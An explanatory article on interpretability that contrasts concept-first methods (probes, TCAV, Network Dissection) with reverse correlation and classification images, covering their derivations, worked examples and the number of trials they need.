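# Finding what a model represents without choosing the concepts in advance

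## Why asking about named concepts can miss what a model uses

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. In much of this work, a researcher picks a named concept, such as stripes, past tense or toxicity, and checks whether the network encodes it. Two other approaches, reverse correlation and dictionary learning, don't need a list of concepts to start from, so they can find things nobody thought to look for. Reverse correlation, which comes from the study of human perception and of nerve cells, involves giving a system random stimuli and using its responses to infer which features of the stimuli caused them. Dictionary learning, now mostly done with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, involves searching the numbers inside a network for recurring components.

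A list of named concepts can leave out something a model uses, as a case from computer vision shows. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers have used to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a small source tag near the edge, typically in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed that one classifier with excellent test scores relied heavily on these tags, which had gone unnoticed until then. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture significantly weakened the "horse" response, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

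Suppose an investigator had tested this classifier only for stripes, wheels and fur. They might have found that fur matters a little, wheels count against "horse", and stripes have no effect. All three findings could be correct, and the investigator would still not know that the classifier was identifying horses by a tag.

That classifier was of an older design, and a neural network trained on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider instead. But neural networks pick up marks of this kind too. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a widely used one that recognises cartons partly by the Chinese-character watermarks on its training pictures. The network that relied on the horse and rider also identified aeroplanes partly by the strip of plain blue padding at the image border. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when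 they inspected heat maps by eye (pictures of which pixels contributed most to an answer), and found it only when they had a program sort the maps into clusters.

### How the concept-first methods work

For each input, each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called its activations. A layer with 500 units produces 500 activations, which we can treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a set of 500 weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results measures how far the point lies along that direction.

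A feature, such as the source tag, is a property of the input that the model encodes and that can affect its output, whether or not people have a word for it. Many researchers suspect that networks store features as directions, so that an activation vector *h* is roughly a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength on that input. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this as a useful hypothesis that nobody has rigorously proved. It appeals to researchers partly because single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for features.

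A probe is a small classifier that tests whether activations contain a named piece of information. To probe for tense, a researcher labels a few thousand sentences as past or present, runs them through the network, records the activations *h* at one layer, and fits a weight vector *w* and a bias *b* so that the score *w·h* + *b* separates the two groups. If the score also separates sentences not used in the fitting, tense is "decodable" from that layer.

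Concept activation vectors take this a step further, towards the model's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, called their procedure TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". The user collects examples of a concept, say 30 pictures of striped things, and a batch of random pictures. A linear classifier separates the activations of the two batches, and the vector *v* perpendicular to its boundary serves as the "striped" direction. Then comes a derivative. For each zebra picture, TCAV computes how the network's zebra score would change if its activations moved slightly along *v*:

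S = ∇*z*(*h*) · *v*

where *z* is the zebra score as a function of the activations *h*. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Since any set of pictures whatever will yield some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tests each unit in a network against 1,197 concepts, using images in which people had outlined or labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and so on. For each unit, it finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions and marks the regions above that level. It then compares those regions with the labelled regions for every concept. The score is the area that the two share divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed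 over the data set. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score passes 0.04.

All three methods return numbers only for concepts someone supplied. Kim and colleagues accept that this sort of interpretation will not cover every human concept, and Bau and colleagues warn that a unit matching a concept absent from their images "will not score well for interpretability". This is awkward in practice because TCAV scores are not shares of a total. If stripes score 0.9 and fur 0.6, there is no remainder to suggest that the model also uses something else. Network Dissection does slightly better because it leaves some units unlabeled, but a low score could mean either that a unit detects something off the list or that it detects nothing coherent.

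### Three ways for a list to fail

The simplest failure is that the concept is missing from the list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created this situation deliberately in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took hand X-rays sorted by bone age, added a hospital tag to those of children before puberty, and trained a model on them. To confirm that the model relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays from the other age groups and required the answer to switch to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. TCAV detected the reliance when the tag was among its concepts. When it was not, a statistical test could not distinguish this model's scores from those of a normal model. Finding no difference over a short list of concepts is weak evidence that none exists, but an investigator with the same list would have had no reason to suspect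 the model. TCAV missed a blurred background, planted in the same way, even when it was on the list.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations from TCAV or one of two other methods, and some saw only the classifier's predictions. The researchers didn't warn half of the participants about spurious signals, and no explanation method led this half to conclusively reject the defective classifiers. Among the participants who were told what to watch for, only those who saw TCAV explanations conclusively rejected them.

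Network Dissection had the same limit on a smaller scale. Bau and colleagues took units in a scene-recognition network that people could interpret, and asked raters whether the automatic labels fitted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed this to having too few suitable colour and texture concepts in their collection.

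A probe can also detect a concept on the list that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the activations with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors used to start training, since probes reached only 60 to 63% on models that started from random vectors.

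Those models predate today's language models, but transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots, can show the same gap. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). The correct closing bracket is the one that matches the most recent bracket still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, yet removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy at all on the harder versions of the task. Blocking only the attention link from the closing position back to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points on long-distance pairs, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. The models may still make some use of the depth directions, because further interventions suggested that such directions help determine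 where the attention goes. The models also had only two layers.

A probe can also do poorly at reading a concept in the places where the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count objects. A probe read the count with about 90% accuracy from a summary position in the middle layers, but swapping the activations there left the answer unchanged. The probe did poorly at the positions of the objects themselves, though changes there altered the answer. A probe's weights also don't show which parts of it matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true-or-false probe on a language model into smaller features and removed some of them. Removing features chosen by taking into account how active they were flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times the rate for the features best aligned with the probe.

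TCAV handles this better than a plain probe because its derivative at least measures whether the output would change along the concept's direction. But that direction can be wrong, and the error is hardest to spot when the listed concept merely correlates with the feature the model uses. If the tagged horse photographs mostly showed riders, for example, a "rider" direction learned from them would be partly a tag direction, and TCAV would attribute the tag's effect to riders.

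Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves that accuracy cannot detect such a mixture. Let T be the concept a probe is supposed to measure and N a correlated nuisance, each either 0 or 1. Compare a clean score, s₁ = T, with a contaminated one, s₂ = T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. The contaminated score is at least 1 when T = 1 and at most α, which is less than 1, when T = 0. Both scores therefore rank every input with T = 1 above every input with T = 0. Both are perfect by the usual measure of a probe's accuracy, but s₂ changes when only N changes.

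Real probes behave much like this. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, using data in which opinions of service and food usually went together. Klein then edited only the sentence about food. Among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, this edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service on one language model, and by 25% to 63% on a second. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect. Using food labels to choose among the probes only reduced it. On the first model, it fell from 69% to between 50% and 54%, and to 34% when the candidates included probes from which Klein had removed the food direction. All of these remedies require someone to name the interfering concept first, so they can't correct for a source tag that nobody has noticed.

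### Whether machines have concepts that people lack

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make a more radical case against working from a list of concepts. They describe human and machine concepts as two partly overlapping sets, and even where they overlap, a machine's concept of "sentiment" probably differs from ours in systematic ways. Human vocabulary developed to describe human concepts, so it will have too few words for machine ones. On their view, probing is a tool for studying concepts people already know, and they propose coining new words for unfamiliar ones.

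Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence comes from board games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo startled experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general pattern unknown to people lay behind the move, but this is a guess because nobody has identified the pattern. The chess example is stronger because researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Confirmation bias is a separate worry. When OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of text fairly well, they called it the "sentiment neuron", and a familiar name like that discourages people from checking how the unit's behavior differs from what they mean by sentiment.

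Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, and they answer several objections. One is that the gap will close as models grow, but they think that superhuman systems will widen it. Another is that existing words suffice, given a long enough description. They largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to think and talk with. If existing words can describe machine concepts, even clumsily, then a missing word is seldom the whole obstacle. "Source tag" is an ordinary phrase, but the investigator who asked about stripes, wheels and fur didn't think to ask about one, and wouldn't have even if every machine concept had a human counterpart. So the case for searching without a list holds even if Hewitt and colleagues are wrong that machine concepts differ from ours.

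Many learned features do match human concepts. Bau and colleagues tested whether their matches were a by-product of having so many labels to try. They randomly rotated the activation space of one layer, which keeps the information intact but mixes the units together, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, also found units significantly more interpretable than chance would predict. In language models, the standard example is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that this direction responds to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in many languages, and reaches its highest values only for the bridge. When researchers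 forced it far above its normal range, the model described itself as the bridge. These examples show that recognisable features exist, but not what share of all features they make up, because a comparison with English labels cannot count the features those labels leave out.

When the concept is already known, supervised methods are also more accurate than unsupervised ones. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and measured how closely the best single output of each method tracked each property. Probes tracked the properties better than sparse autoencoders, generally by a wide margin, until the properties became almost perfectly correlated in the training data. They recommend supervised methods when one knows beforehand what to look for. The test covers only four well-defined properties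 in artificial sentences, but there is little reason to expect labels to stop helping elsewhere. Barez and colleagues similarly hold that methods with predefined concepts suit known concepts, and that discovery methods may suit the search for unforeseen failures.

### What "without choosing the concepts in advance" leaves to choose

An analysis works without concepts chosen in advance if nobody supplies labels or examples of the property it might find. The investigator still chooses which response to explain, which inputs or coordinates to vary, what assumptions to make when fitting, and which words to use to describe the result.

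The response might be a classifier's final answer, the score behind that answer, or the activation of one unit, and a feature that has no effect on the chosen response will not appear. The choice of inputs matters as much. Random noise confined to the middle of a photograph would never have reached the source tag, and a dictionary learned from English prose may contain nothing about computer code. The methods also depend on assumptions about the system. A simple average of noise works best if the system adds up evidence pixel by pixel, and sparse autoencoders differ in the geometry they assume. Mueller and colleagues note that one common type assumes a flat boundary between inputs with and without a feature, while another assumes that features differ by angle. Naming the features brings human vocabulary back in. For one unit that Bau and colleagues examined, their program's label was "crosswalk"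 and a person's was "horizontal lines", which lead to different predictions about whether the unit would respond to a striped shirt.

Reverse correlation on a category still requires the experimenter to choose a question in advance. An observer, either a person or a classifier, sees a series of noisy images and answers "is this an 8?" for each one. The average noise on the "yes" trials minus the average noise on the "no" trials estimates which pixels pushed the answer one way or the other. Nobody has to specify loops or crossing strokes beforehand, and if the observer relies on a smudge in the corner, the estimate can show that too. But because the question is fixed, the result only concerns what makes this observer say "8".

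When the experiment is run on a hidden unit, one inside the network, it uses the unit's activation instead of a yes-or-no answer. Someone still has to choose the unit, but the experiment needs no human category. The resulting average may not resemble anything people have a word for.

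## Estimating a template by averaging noise

To find out what drives the answers to a question like "is this an 8?", an investigator using reverse correlation takes six steps:

1. Choose the response to explain, here the answer "yes" or "no".
2. Generate a fresh pattern of random noise for every trial. In white noise, the simplest kind, each pixel gets its own independent random number with mean zero.
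3. Add the noise to a base stimulus, such as a faint 8, or present the noise alone.
4. Record the response, the base stimulus and the exact noise pattern.
5. Average the noise from all the "yes" trials, and separately the noise from all the "no" trials.
6. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average, pixel by pixel.

The result, called a classification image, estimates the observer's template, which is the pattern of weights that a simple model assumes the observer compares with each input. If a pixel has no influence on the answer, it will be bright about as often on "yes" trials as on "no" trials, and its difference will shrink towards zero as trials accumulate. The difference will be positive for a pixel whose brightness favours "yes" and negative for one whose brightness favours "no". Step 5 uses only the noise because, if half the trials contained a faint 8, averaging whole stimuli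 would put an 8 into the result for any observer who was right more often than not.

The noise also has to be strong enough to change some answers, but not so strong that the observer just guesses. In *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*, Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) played "aba" or "ada" in noise 10,000 times to each of three listeners, and kept adjusting the loudness of the speech so that about 75% of answers were correct. The classification images suggested that listeners relied on a short glide in one of the voice's resonances, which phoneticians had long suspected was a cue for telling "b" from "d".

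### From hearing experiments to nerve cells

The method began in hearing research. *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) describes a graduate student, evidently Ahumada himself, who in 1965 taped the sounds of a tone-detection experiment to find which features of the noise correlated with the listeners' answers. The tones were so faint that they weren't visible in the digitised tapes. The student narrowed the band of noise, switched it on only when a tone might occur, and played the tape repeatedly to average out the listener's inconsistency.

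In one of the earliest uses of the method, Ahumada and Lovell (1971) replaced the tapes with computer-generated sounds, so they knew the strength of every frequency component on every trial. Listeners tried to detect a 500-hertz tone. Ahumada and Lovell then fitted a regression that predicted the average rating from the energy in each component, which gave each frequency a weight. Several weights were negative, meaning that energy at those frequencies made listeners less inclined to report a tone. The weights also differed between trials with a tone and trials without one. This difference is evidence against the simplest model of the listener, a single linear filter, which would produce the same weights on both.

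Ahumada's first visual classification image, from 1996, came from a vernier task, which tests how finely people can judge whether two lines are level. The left line stayed in place, and the right one was either level with it or one pixel higher. Ahumada was the observer for 1,600 trials. Only the right line's position varied, so an ideal observer would have put weights only on that side. The classification image had weights on both sides and was blurrier than the optics of the eye would predict. Ahumada's explanation is that the observer was unsure of the lines' exact position and so had to compare them.

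Ahumada and Beard later tried to determine whether people do such tasks by judging orientation or by measuring position, but the images they obtained fitted both theories. This is a general limit of the method. A template shows which pixels affect the response and in which direction, but quite different mechanisms can apply the same weights.

Physiologists make nearly the same calculation for single nerve cells. An experimenter presents random stimuli, waits for the cell to fire, and averages the stimuli that came just before each spike. Looking backwards from the spike gave reverse correlation its name. The spike-triggered average is

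STA = Σ *r*ᵢ*n*ᵢ / Σ *r*ᵢ

where *n*ᵢ is the noise on trial *i* and *r*ᵢ is the number of spikes that followed it. SPIE's *Classification images aid understanding of visual task performance and diagnosis* describes the psychological version as similar, except that the observer's behaviour takes the place of the neuron's firing rate.

For a unit in an artificial network, *r*ᵢ is the unit's activation. Activations can be negative, so the denominator may come close to zero, and it is safer to compute the covariance, the average of (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)*n*ᵢ, where *r̄* is the mean activation. For yes/no answers, if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, and a share *p* of the answers are "yes", the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the classification image. The two estimates therefore differ only in scale, and the same method works for a classifier's answers and its hidden units. *White Noise Analysis of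 Neural Networks* (2019) applies the classification-image formula to networks in this way.

### Why the average is proportional to the template

The usual justification rests on the linear observer model. The observer answers "yes" when

*w·x* + *ε* > *c*

where *x* is the stimulus, *w* is the template, *ε* is internal noise and *c* is a criterion. The product *w·x* is a weighted sum, like a probe's score but taken over pixels. Internal noise accounts for the fact that people often give different answers to the same image. An ordinary image classifier with fixed weights has none. A language model that samples its answers at random does, because sampling "yes" with some probability is equivalent to adding noise to a score before comparing it with a criterion.

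Suppose that *x* = *s* + *n*, where *s* is a fixed base stimulus and *n* is Gaussian white noise with variance 1 at each pixel. Scale *w* to length 1, which changes no answers if *ε* and *c* are scaled with it. Now split the noise into a part along the template and a remainder *u*:

*n* = (*w·n*)*w* + *u*

The remainder is perpendicular to *w*, so it contributes nothing to *w·x*, and the answer depends on the noise only through the single number *w·n*. In Gaussian white noise, *u* and *w·n* are also statistically independent. Knowing the answer therefore tells us nothing about *u*, which averages zero on "yes" trials and on "no" trials alike. This leaves

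E[*n* | yes] − E[*n* | no] = (E[*w·n* | yes] − E[*w·n* | no]) *w*

where E stands for the expected average. The bracket is a single number, and it is positive because a larger *w·n* makes "yes" more likely. So the expected classification image is the template multiplied by a positive constant.

Ahumada proves the same result by rotating the axes so that one of them lies along *w*, and also works out the averages. If the internal noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *γ*, they imply that the constant is

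*φ*(*z*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)√(1 + *γ*²)]

Here *p* is the share of "yes" answers, *z* is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area below it, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve there. Internal noise makes the expected image fainter without changing its shape. When internal noise is as strong as the contribution of the external noise (*γ* = 1), the image keeps 71% of its strength. Investigators can measure *γ* by presenting the same noise twice and comparing the answers. An observer with *γ* = 1 who says "yes" half the time would repeat the earlier answer on two-thirds of the pairs, while an observer without internal noise would always repeat it.

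A bias towards "yes" or "no" doesn't change the template's shape either. But the proof assumes a linear observer, and *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* argues that human observers are not linear.

### A three-pixel example

The proof also requires the noise to be Gaussian. An image of three pixels, each either +1 or −1, illustrates why. It has only eight possible patterns. In the table, two observers with no internal noise and a criterion of zero see each pattern once.

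| Noise pattern | Score with template (1, 1, −1) | Answer | Score with template (2, 1, 0) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 1 | yes | 3 | yes |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 3 | yes | 3 | yes |
| (+1, −1, +1) | −1 | no | 1 | yes |
| (+1, −1, −1) | 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| (−1, +1, +1) | −1 | no | −1 | no |
| (−1, +1, −1) | 1 | yes | −1 | no |
| (−1, −1, +1) | −3 | no | −3 | no |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −1 | no | −3 | no |

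For the observer with template (1, 1, −1), the four "yes" patterns average (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and the four "no" patterns average (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the "no" average from the "yes" average gives (1, 1, −1), which is the template.

For the observer with template (2, 1, 0), the "yes" patterns average (1, 0, 0) and the "no" patterns (−1, 0, 0), so the classification image is (2, 0, 0), which misses the second weight. The first pixel always contributes +2 or −2 and the second only +1 or −1, so the second never changes an answer. More trials or better statistics would not recover its weight, because an observer with template (1, 0, 0) would give the same answers to all eight patterns. In Gaussian noise, the first pixel is sometimes close to zero, so the second sometimes decides the answer. The expected classification image would then be about (1.43, 0.71, 0), with the weights in the correct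 ratio of two to one.

Internal noise restores part of the second pixel's lost weight, because it sometimes leaves the score close enough to the criterion for that pixel to matter. If this observer had Gaussian internal noise with a standard deviation of 2, the ±1 patterns would give about (1.25, 0.48, 0). The second weight would still be too small, at 39% of the first instead of 50%. Fitting a generalised linear model can correct this. The fit finds the weights that make the recorded answers most probable under the linear observer model, so the noise in the stimuli doesn't need to be Gaussian. Varnet and colleagues used this approach because the energy of a sound at each moment and frequency generally doesn't follow a bell curve. Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, counts this reformulation among the key developments in the method.

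±1 noise does little harm when thousands of pixels matter about equally, because the sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian. It can do harm when a few inputs carry most of the weight. For example, if a classifier relies mainly on a source tag and only slightly on fur, and the noise only switches the tag fully on or off, the fur might never change the classifier's answer.

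### Two signals and correlated noise

In many experiments each trial contains one of two signals, for example a 3 or an 8, and the observer says which. Call the 3 signal 0 and the 8 signal 1, and let "yes" mean "8". The standard formula sorts the noise into four groups:

*ŵ* = *n̄*(0, yes) − *n̄*(0, no) + *n̄*(1, yes) − *n̄*(1, no)

where *ŵ* is the estimated template and *n̄*(0, yes) is the average noise on trials that contained a 3 and drew the answer "8". Each of the four averages is, in expectation, a multiple of the template, positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The signs in the formula make them add up.

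Ahumada's original decision to combine the groups this way was partly arbitrary. Error trials had seemed to give clearer images than correct trials, and later theory explains why. If an observer makes 25% errors on a signal, the average noise on the error trials is expected to be three times as strong as on the correct trials, because errors require unusual noise. Equal weighting is close to optimal when both signals are equally common and equally hard. Otherwise, Ahumada recommends giving more weight to the pair of averages from the signal that appears more often or causes more errors. With equal numbers of trials and error rates of 30% and 5%, the pair from the signal with 30% errors should count about 3.4 times as much.

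Looking at the two pairs separately before adding them is useful because a linear observer should produce the same shape in both, apart from random error. In Ahumada and Lovell's hearing data, the weights with a tone differed from those without one, which a single combined average would have hidden.

Correlated noise needs a further correction. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.5, and the observer uses only the first, so that *w* = (1, 0). When the first pixel is bright, the second tends to be bright too, so the expected difference between the averages is proportional to (1, 0.5). The second pixel seems to matter although the observer ignores it. In general, for Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the expected difference is proportional to Σ*w*, so multiplying it by the inverse Σ⁻¹ recovers *w* up to a scale factor. In the example, this turns (1, 0.5) back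 into (1, 0).

*Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* (Abbey and Eckstein, 2014) applied the correction by replacing each noise pattern *n* with Σ⁻¹*n* before using the four-term formula. Observers looked for a small bright bump in four textures, from white noise to cloudy patterns dominated by coarse variation. The corrected images showed that people changed their template with the texture, but less than an ideal observer would. They gave coarse variation too little weight in white noise and too much in the cloudier textures. Without the correction, these differences would have been mixed up with the correlations in the noise.

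Ordinary linear regression of the responses on the noise includes the same correction. Its formula is (*N*ᵀ*N*)⁻¹*N*ᵀ*r*, where each row of the matrix *N* is one noise pattern and *r* is the list of responses. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023) explains that researchers usually omit the inverse when the noise is uncorrelated, which leaves a simple average.

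### Looking for an S that is not there

Every method described so far works even when the stimulus contains no signal. In the best-known demonstration, *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns (2003) asked people to detect the letter S in images of pure white noise. Each participant completed 20,000 trials and firmly believed that an S had appeared in some of them. Gosselin and Schyns related the answers to the noise and smoothed the result, and an S emerged for each participant. One participant's S closely resembled a lower-case Verdana "s" with its width rescaled. In a second experiment, people likewise saw a smile on a face when none was there.

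If the stimulus contains a real S, it is harder to tell where an S in the result came from. People might learn its shape from the trials where it is easy to see, and the average would then partly describe the experimenter's letter. A base image causes a similar problem. Roop and colleagues note that adding noise to a picture of a face makes observers more likely to report a face, which reduces the number of trials needed but also biases the result towards that particular face. Pure white-noise patterns average out to uniform grey, so apart from chance fluctuations, an S can appear in the difference only if the observer sorted the patterns in a way that favoured S-like ones. Goffaux, Jacques and colleagues used white noise for this reason in a study of brain activity, in which sixteen people looked for faces in 400 images. None of the images contained a face, so a face on the screen could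 not explain what distinguished the "face" trials from the others.

However, the instruction to look for an S supplied the concept, so the experiment could not have discovered a category that nobody had named. It could still discover the form of the S that the participants were looking for, along with anything else in the noise that affected their answers. In a later experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns, five people each looked for faces in about 10,500 noise images, none of which contained a face. The instruction had mentioned only a face, but the researchers made out a nose, a mouth and the outline of a chin in the averages of three observers, and a hairstyle in one.

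Researchers may also see a face in these averages that isn't there, because they are looking for one in a blurry picture, much as the participants were. A stricter test is to use the average as a template to predict answers that weren't used to compute it. When Roop and colleagues did this with the face data, one observer's ordinary average predicted the answers with 56% accuracy, weighting "yes" and "no" trials equally, where guessing would give 50%. That average had picked up something real, but it left most of the variation in the answers unexplained. Internal noise and random error in the template would both lower the accuracy, so the low figure doesn't show that the observer was using something other than a face.

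Researchers also disagree about whether the recovered image reflects a picture stored in the mind. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *You are about to see pictorial representations!*, offered the method as evidence against the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued against picture-like mental representations. Discover's coverage of the face experiment pointed out that some theorists go further and deny that internal representations exist at all. The classification image can't settle this, because it would look like a picture in any case. It has one value per pixel because the noise did, and any system that computes the same weighted sum will produce the same image, whether or not it stores a picture of an S. Similarly, an 8-shaped average from a neural network classifier shows how its answers depend on the pixels, but doesn't establish that the network contains an image of an 8.

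### Which response to record

Yes/no answers suit a machine observer when the investigator has only black-box access and the system returns only a label. The main risk is that the classifier gives every noise image the same label, which leaves one of the two averages empty and the experiment without a result. Adding the noise to a base image near the boundary between two labels usually solves this, but the result then depends on that image. A classifier with fixed weights has an advantage over people because its criterion does not drift from trial to trial. Abbey and Eckstein suspected that such drift might be one reason their human observers did relatively badly at yes/no detection.

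In a two-alternative task, the observer sees two noisy stimuli and picks the one that looks more like an 8. The investigator subtracts the rejected noise from the chosen noise on each trial and averages the differences across trials. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two noise patterns, and any signals are the same in both stimuli, a linear observer picks the first when *w·*(*n*₁ − *n*₂) + *ε* > 0. The difference between two independent patterns of Gaussian white noise is also Gaussian white noise, so the earlier proof still applies. *Classification image analysis* develops the estimate and its statistical tests for this design.

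The two-alternative task suits a chat model that accepts two images at once, especially one that would answer "no" to every noise image shown alone. The model has to choose one of the two, so neither needs to look convincingly like an 8. A preference for the first image acts like a shifted criterion, which weakens the estimate but doesn't distort its shape. This is a serious problem only if the model picks the first image nearly every time. Randomising the order won't fix that, but it keeps the preference from favouring one kind of stimulus.

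When a system outputs a numerical score, recording the score is almost always better than recording a yes/no answer. In the three-pixel example, the estimate of the template (2, 1, 0) lost the second weight because the answers showed only whether the score was above zero. Multiplying each pattern by its score instead, then averaging over all eight, gives exactly (2, 1, 0), even with ±1 noise. For a classifier that reports a probability *P*, the log-odds, log[*P*/(1 − *P*)], is usually better than *P* itself. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so a pixel that shifts the score substantially may hardly change them.

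Ratings from people or chat models fall in between. A scale from 1 to 10 can carry more information than a yes or no, but not much more if the observer uses only two or three of its values. Listeners in Ahumada's early experiments gave ratings, and averaging them over repeated presentations reduced the internal noise. Repetition would also help with a chat model that samples its answers, but not with a classifier that always returns the same score for the same input.

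In another task, Abbey and Eckstein had people click where they thought the bump was. They centred each noise pattern on the clicked point and averaged only the trials with wrong clicks, about a fifth of the total. The resulting images were generally clearer than those from yes/no detection, which had used every trial. An object detector, a program that draws boxes around the things it finds, would allow the same analysis, because each false detection has a position.

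## How many trials a template needs

A classification image matches the template only on average, because any finite experiment leaves some random noise in the image. The usual measure of this noise is the cosine between the estimated image and the true template. The cosine is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products, divided by the length of each (the square root of the sum of its squared values). A cosine of 1 means the two have the same shape, and a cosine near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

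### The expected match

Take the linear observer of the last section, with a template of length 1, and white Gaussian noise with variance 1 at each of *d* pixels. Suppose the observer says "yes" on half of *n* trials. The expected classification image is then the template multiplied by a constant *k*, and with *p* = ½ the earlier formula gives

*k* = √(8/π) / √(1 + *γ*²) ≈ 1.6 / √(1 + *γ*²)

where *γ*² is the variance of the internal noise divided by the variance that the external noise contributes to the observer's score.

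Chance adds an error to every pixel. The "yes" average comes from about *n*/2 trials, so each of its pixels has a variance of about 2/*n*. The "no" average has the same variance, and the variance of the difference is 4/*n*. Over *d* pixels, the squared errors add up to about 4*d*/*n*. In a space with hundreds of dimensions a random error is almost perpendicular to the template, so by Pythagoras the estimated image has a length of about √(*k*² + 4*d*/*n*). The cosine is *k* divided by that length, which simplifies to

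cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π*d*(1 + *γ*²) / (2*n*))

The number of trials needed for a given match therefore grows in proportion to *d*, however simple the template is, because the pixels that the observer ignores still contribute errors. Internal noise multiplies the number of trials by 1 + *γ*², so an observer with *γ* = 1 needs twice as many. The factor π/2 arises from recording only "yes" or "no". If the investigator averages numerical scores instead, the factor becomes 1, which reduces the number of trials by about a third.

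For an observer without internal noise, the formula gives these values:

| Image | Dimensions | Trials | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 10,000 | 0.94 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000,000 | 0.90 |

A cosine of 0.9 takes about 6.7 trials per dimension, and a cosine of 0.99 takes about 77. So the small image needs some 5,250 trials to reach 0.9, and the large one needs about a million. People in a face experiment described below took 34 minutes on average to complete 1,000 trials. At that pace, 5,250 trials would take about three hours and a million would take about 570 hours. Running a million images through a network is manageable on the investigator's own computer but could be expensive through a paid interface. An investigator who can compute gradients can find the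 template with much less work, and using noise with fewer independent parts reduces *d*.

An image with a cosine of 0.20 to the template looks like noise, because only 4% of its squared length comes from the template. But 0.20 is far above chance, since two unrelated random images with 150,528 values typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

Most of the trials in the table are needed only because the feature isn't chosen beforehand. An investigator who already has a candidate template, such as a picture of the source tag, can multiply each noise pattern by it and add up the products to get one number per trial. The number of trials needed then doesn't depend on the image size. If the candidate is exactly right and the observer has no internal noise, the average of this number differs by about 1.6 between "yes" and "no" trials, with a standard error of at most 2/√*n* for *n* trials. After 100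 trials the difference is about eight standard errors, whether the image has 784 dimensions or 150,528.

### What experiments with people have used

Trial counts in human experiments vary widely. Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch (2017), in *Visualising mental representations*, note that the images in the search for an S were only 50 by 50 pixels, so each participant's 20,000 trials came to eight per pixel. If the observer says "yes" half the time, that is enough for an expected cosine of 0.91 without internal noise and 0.85 with *γ* = 1. A later study of facial expressions put white noise over a picture of a face and still used 12,000 trials per participant.

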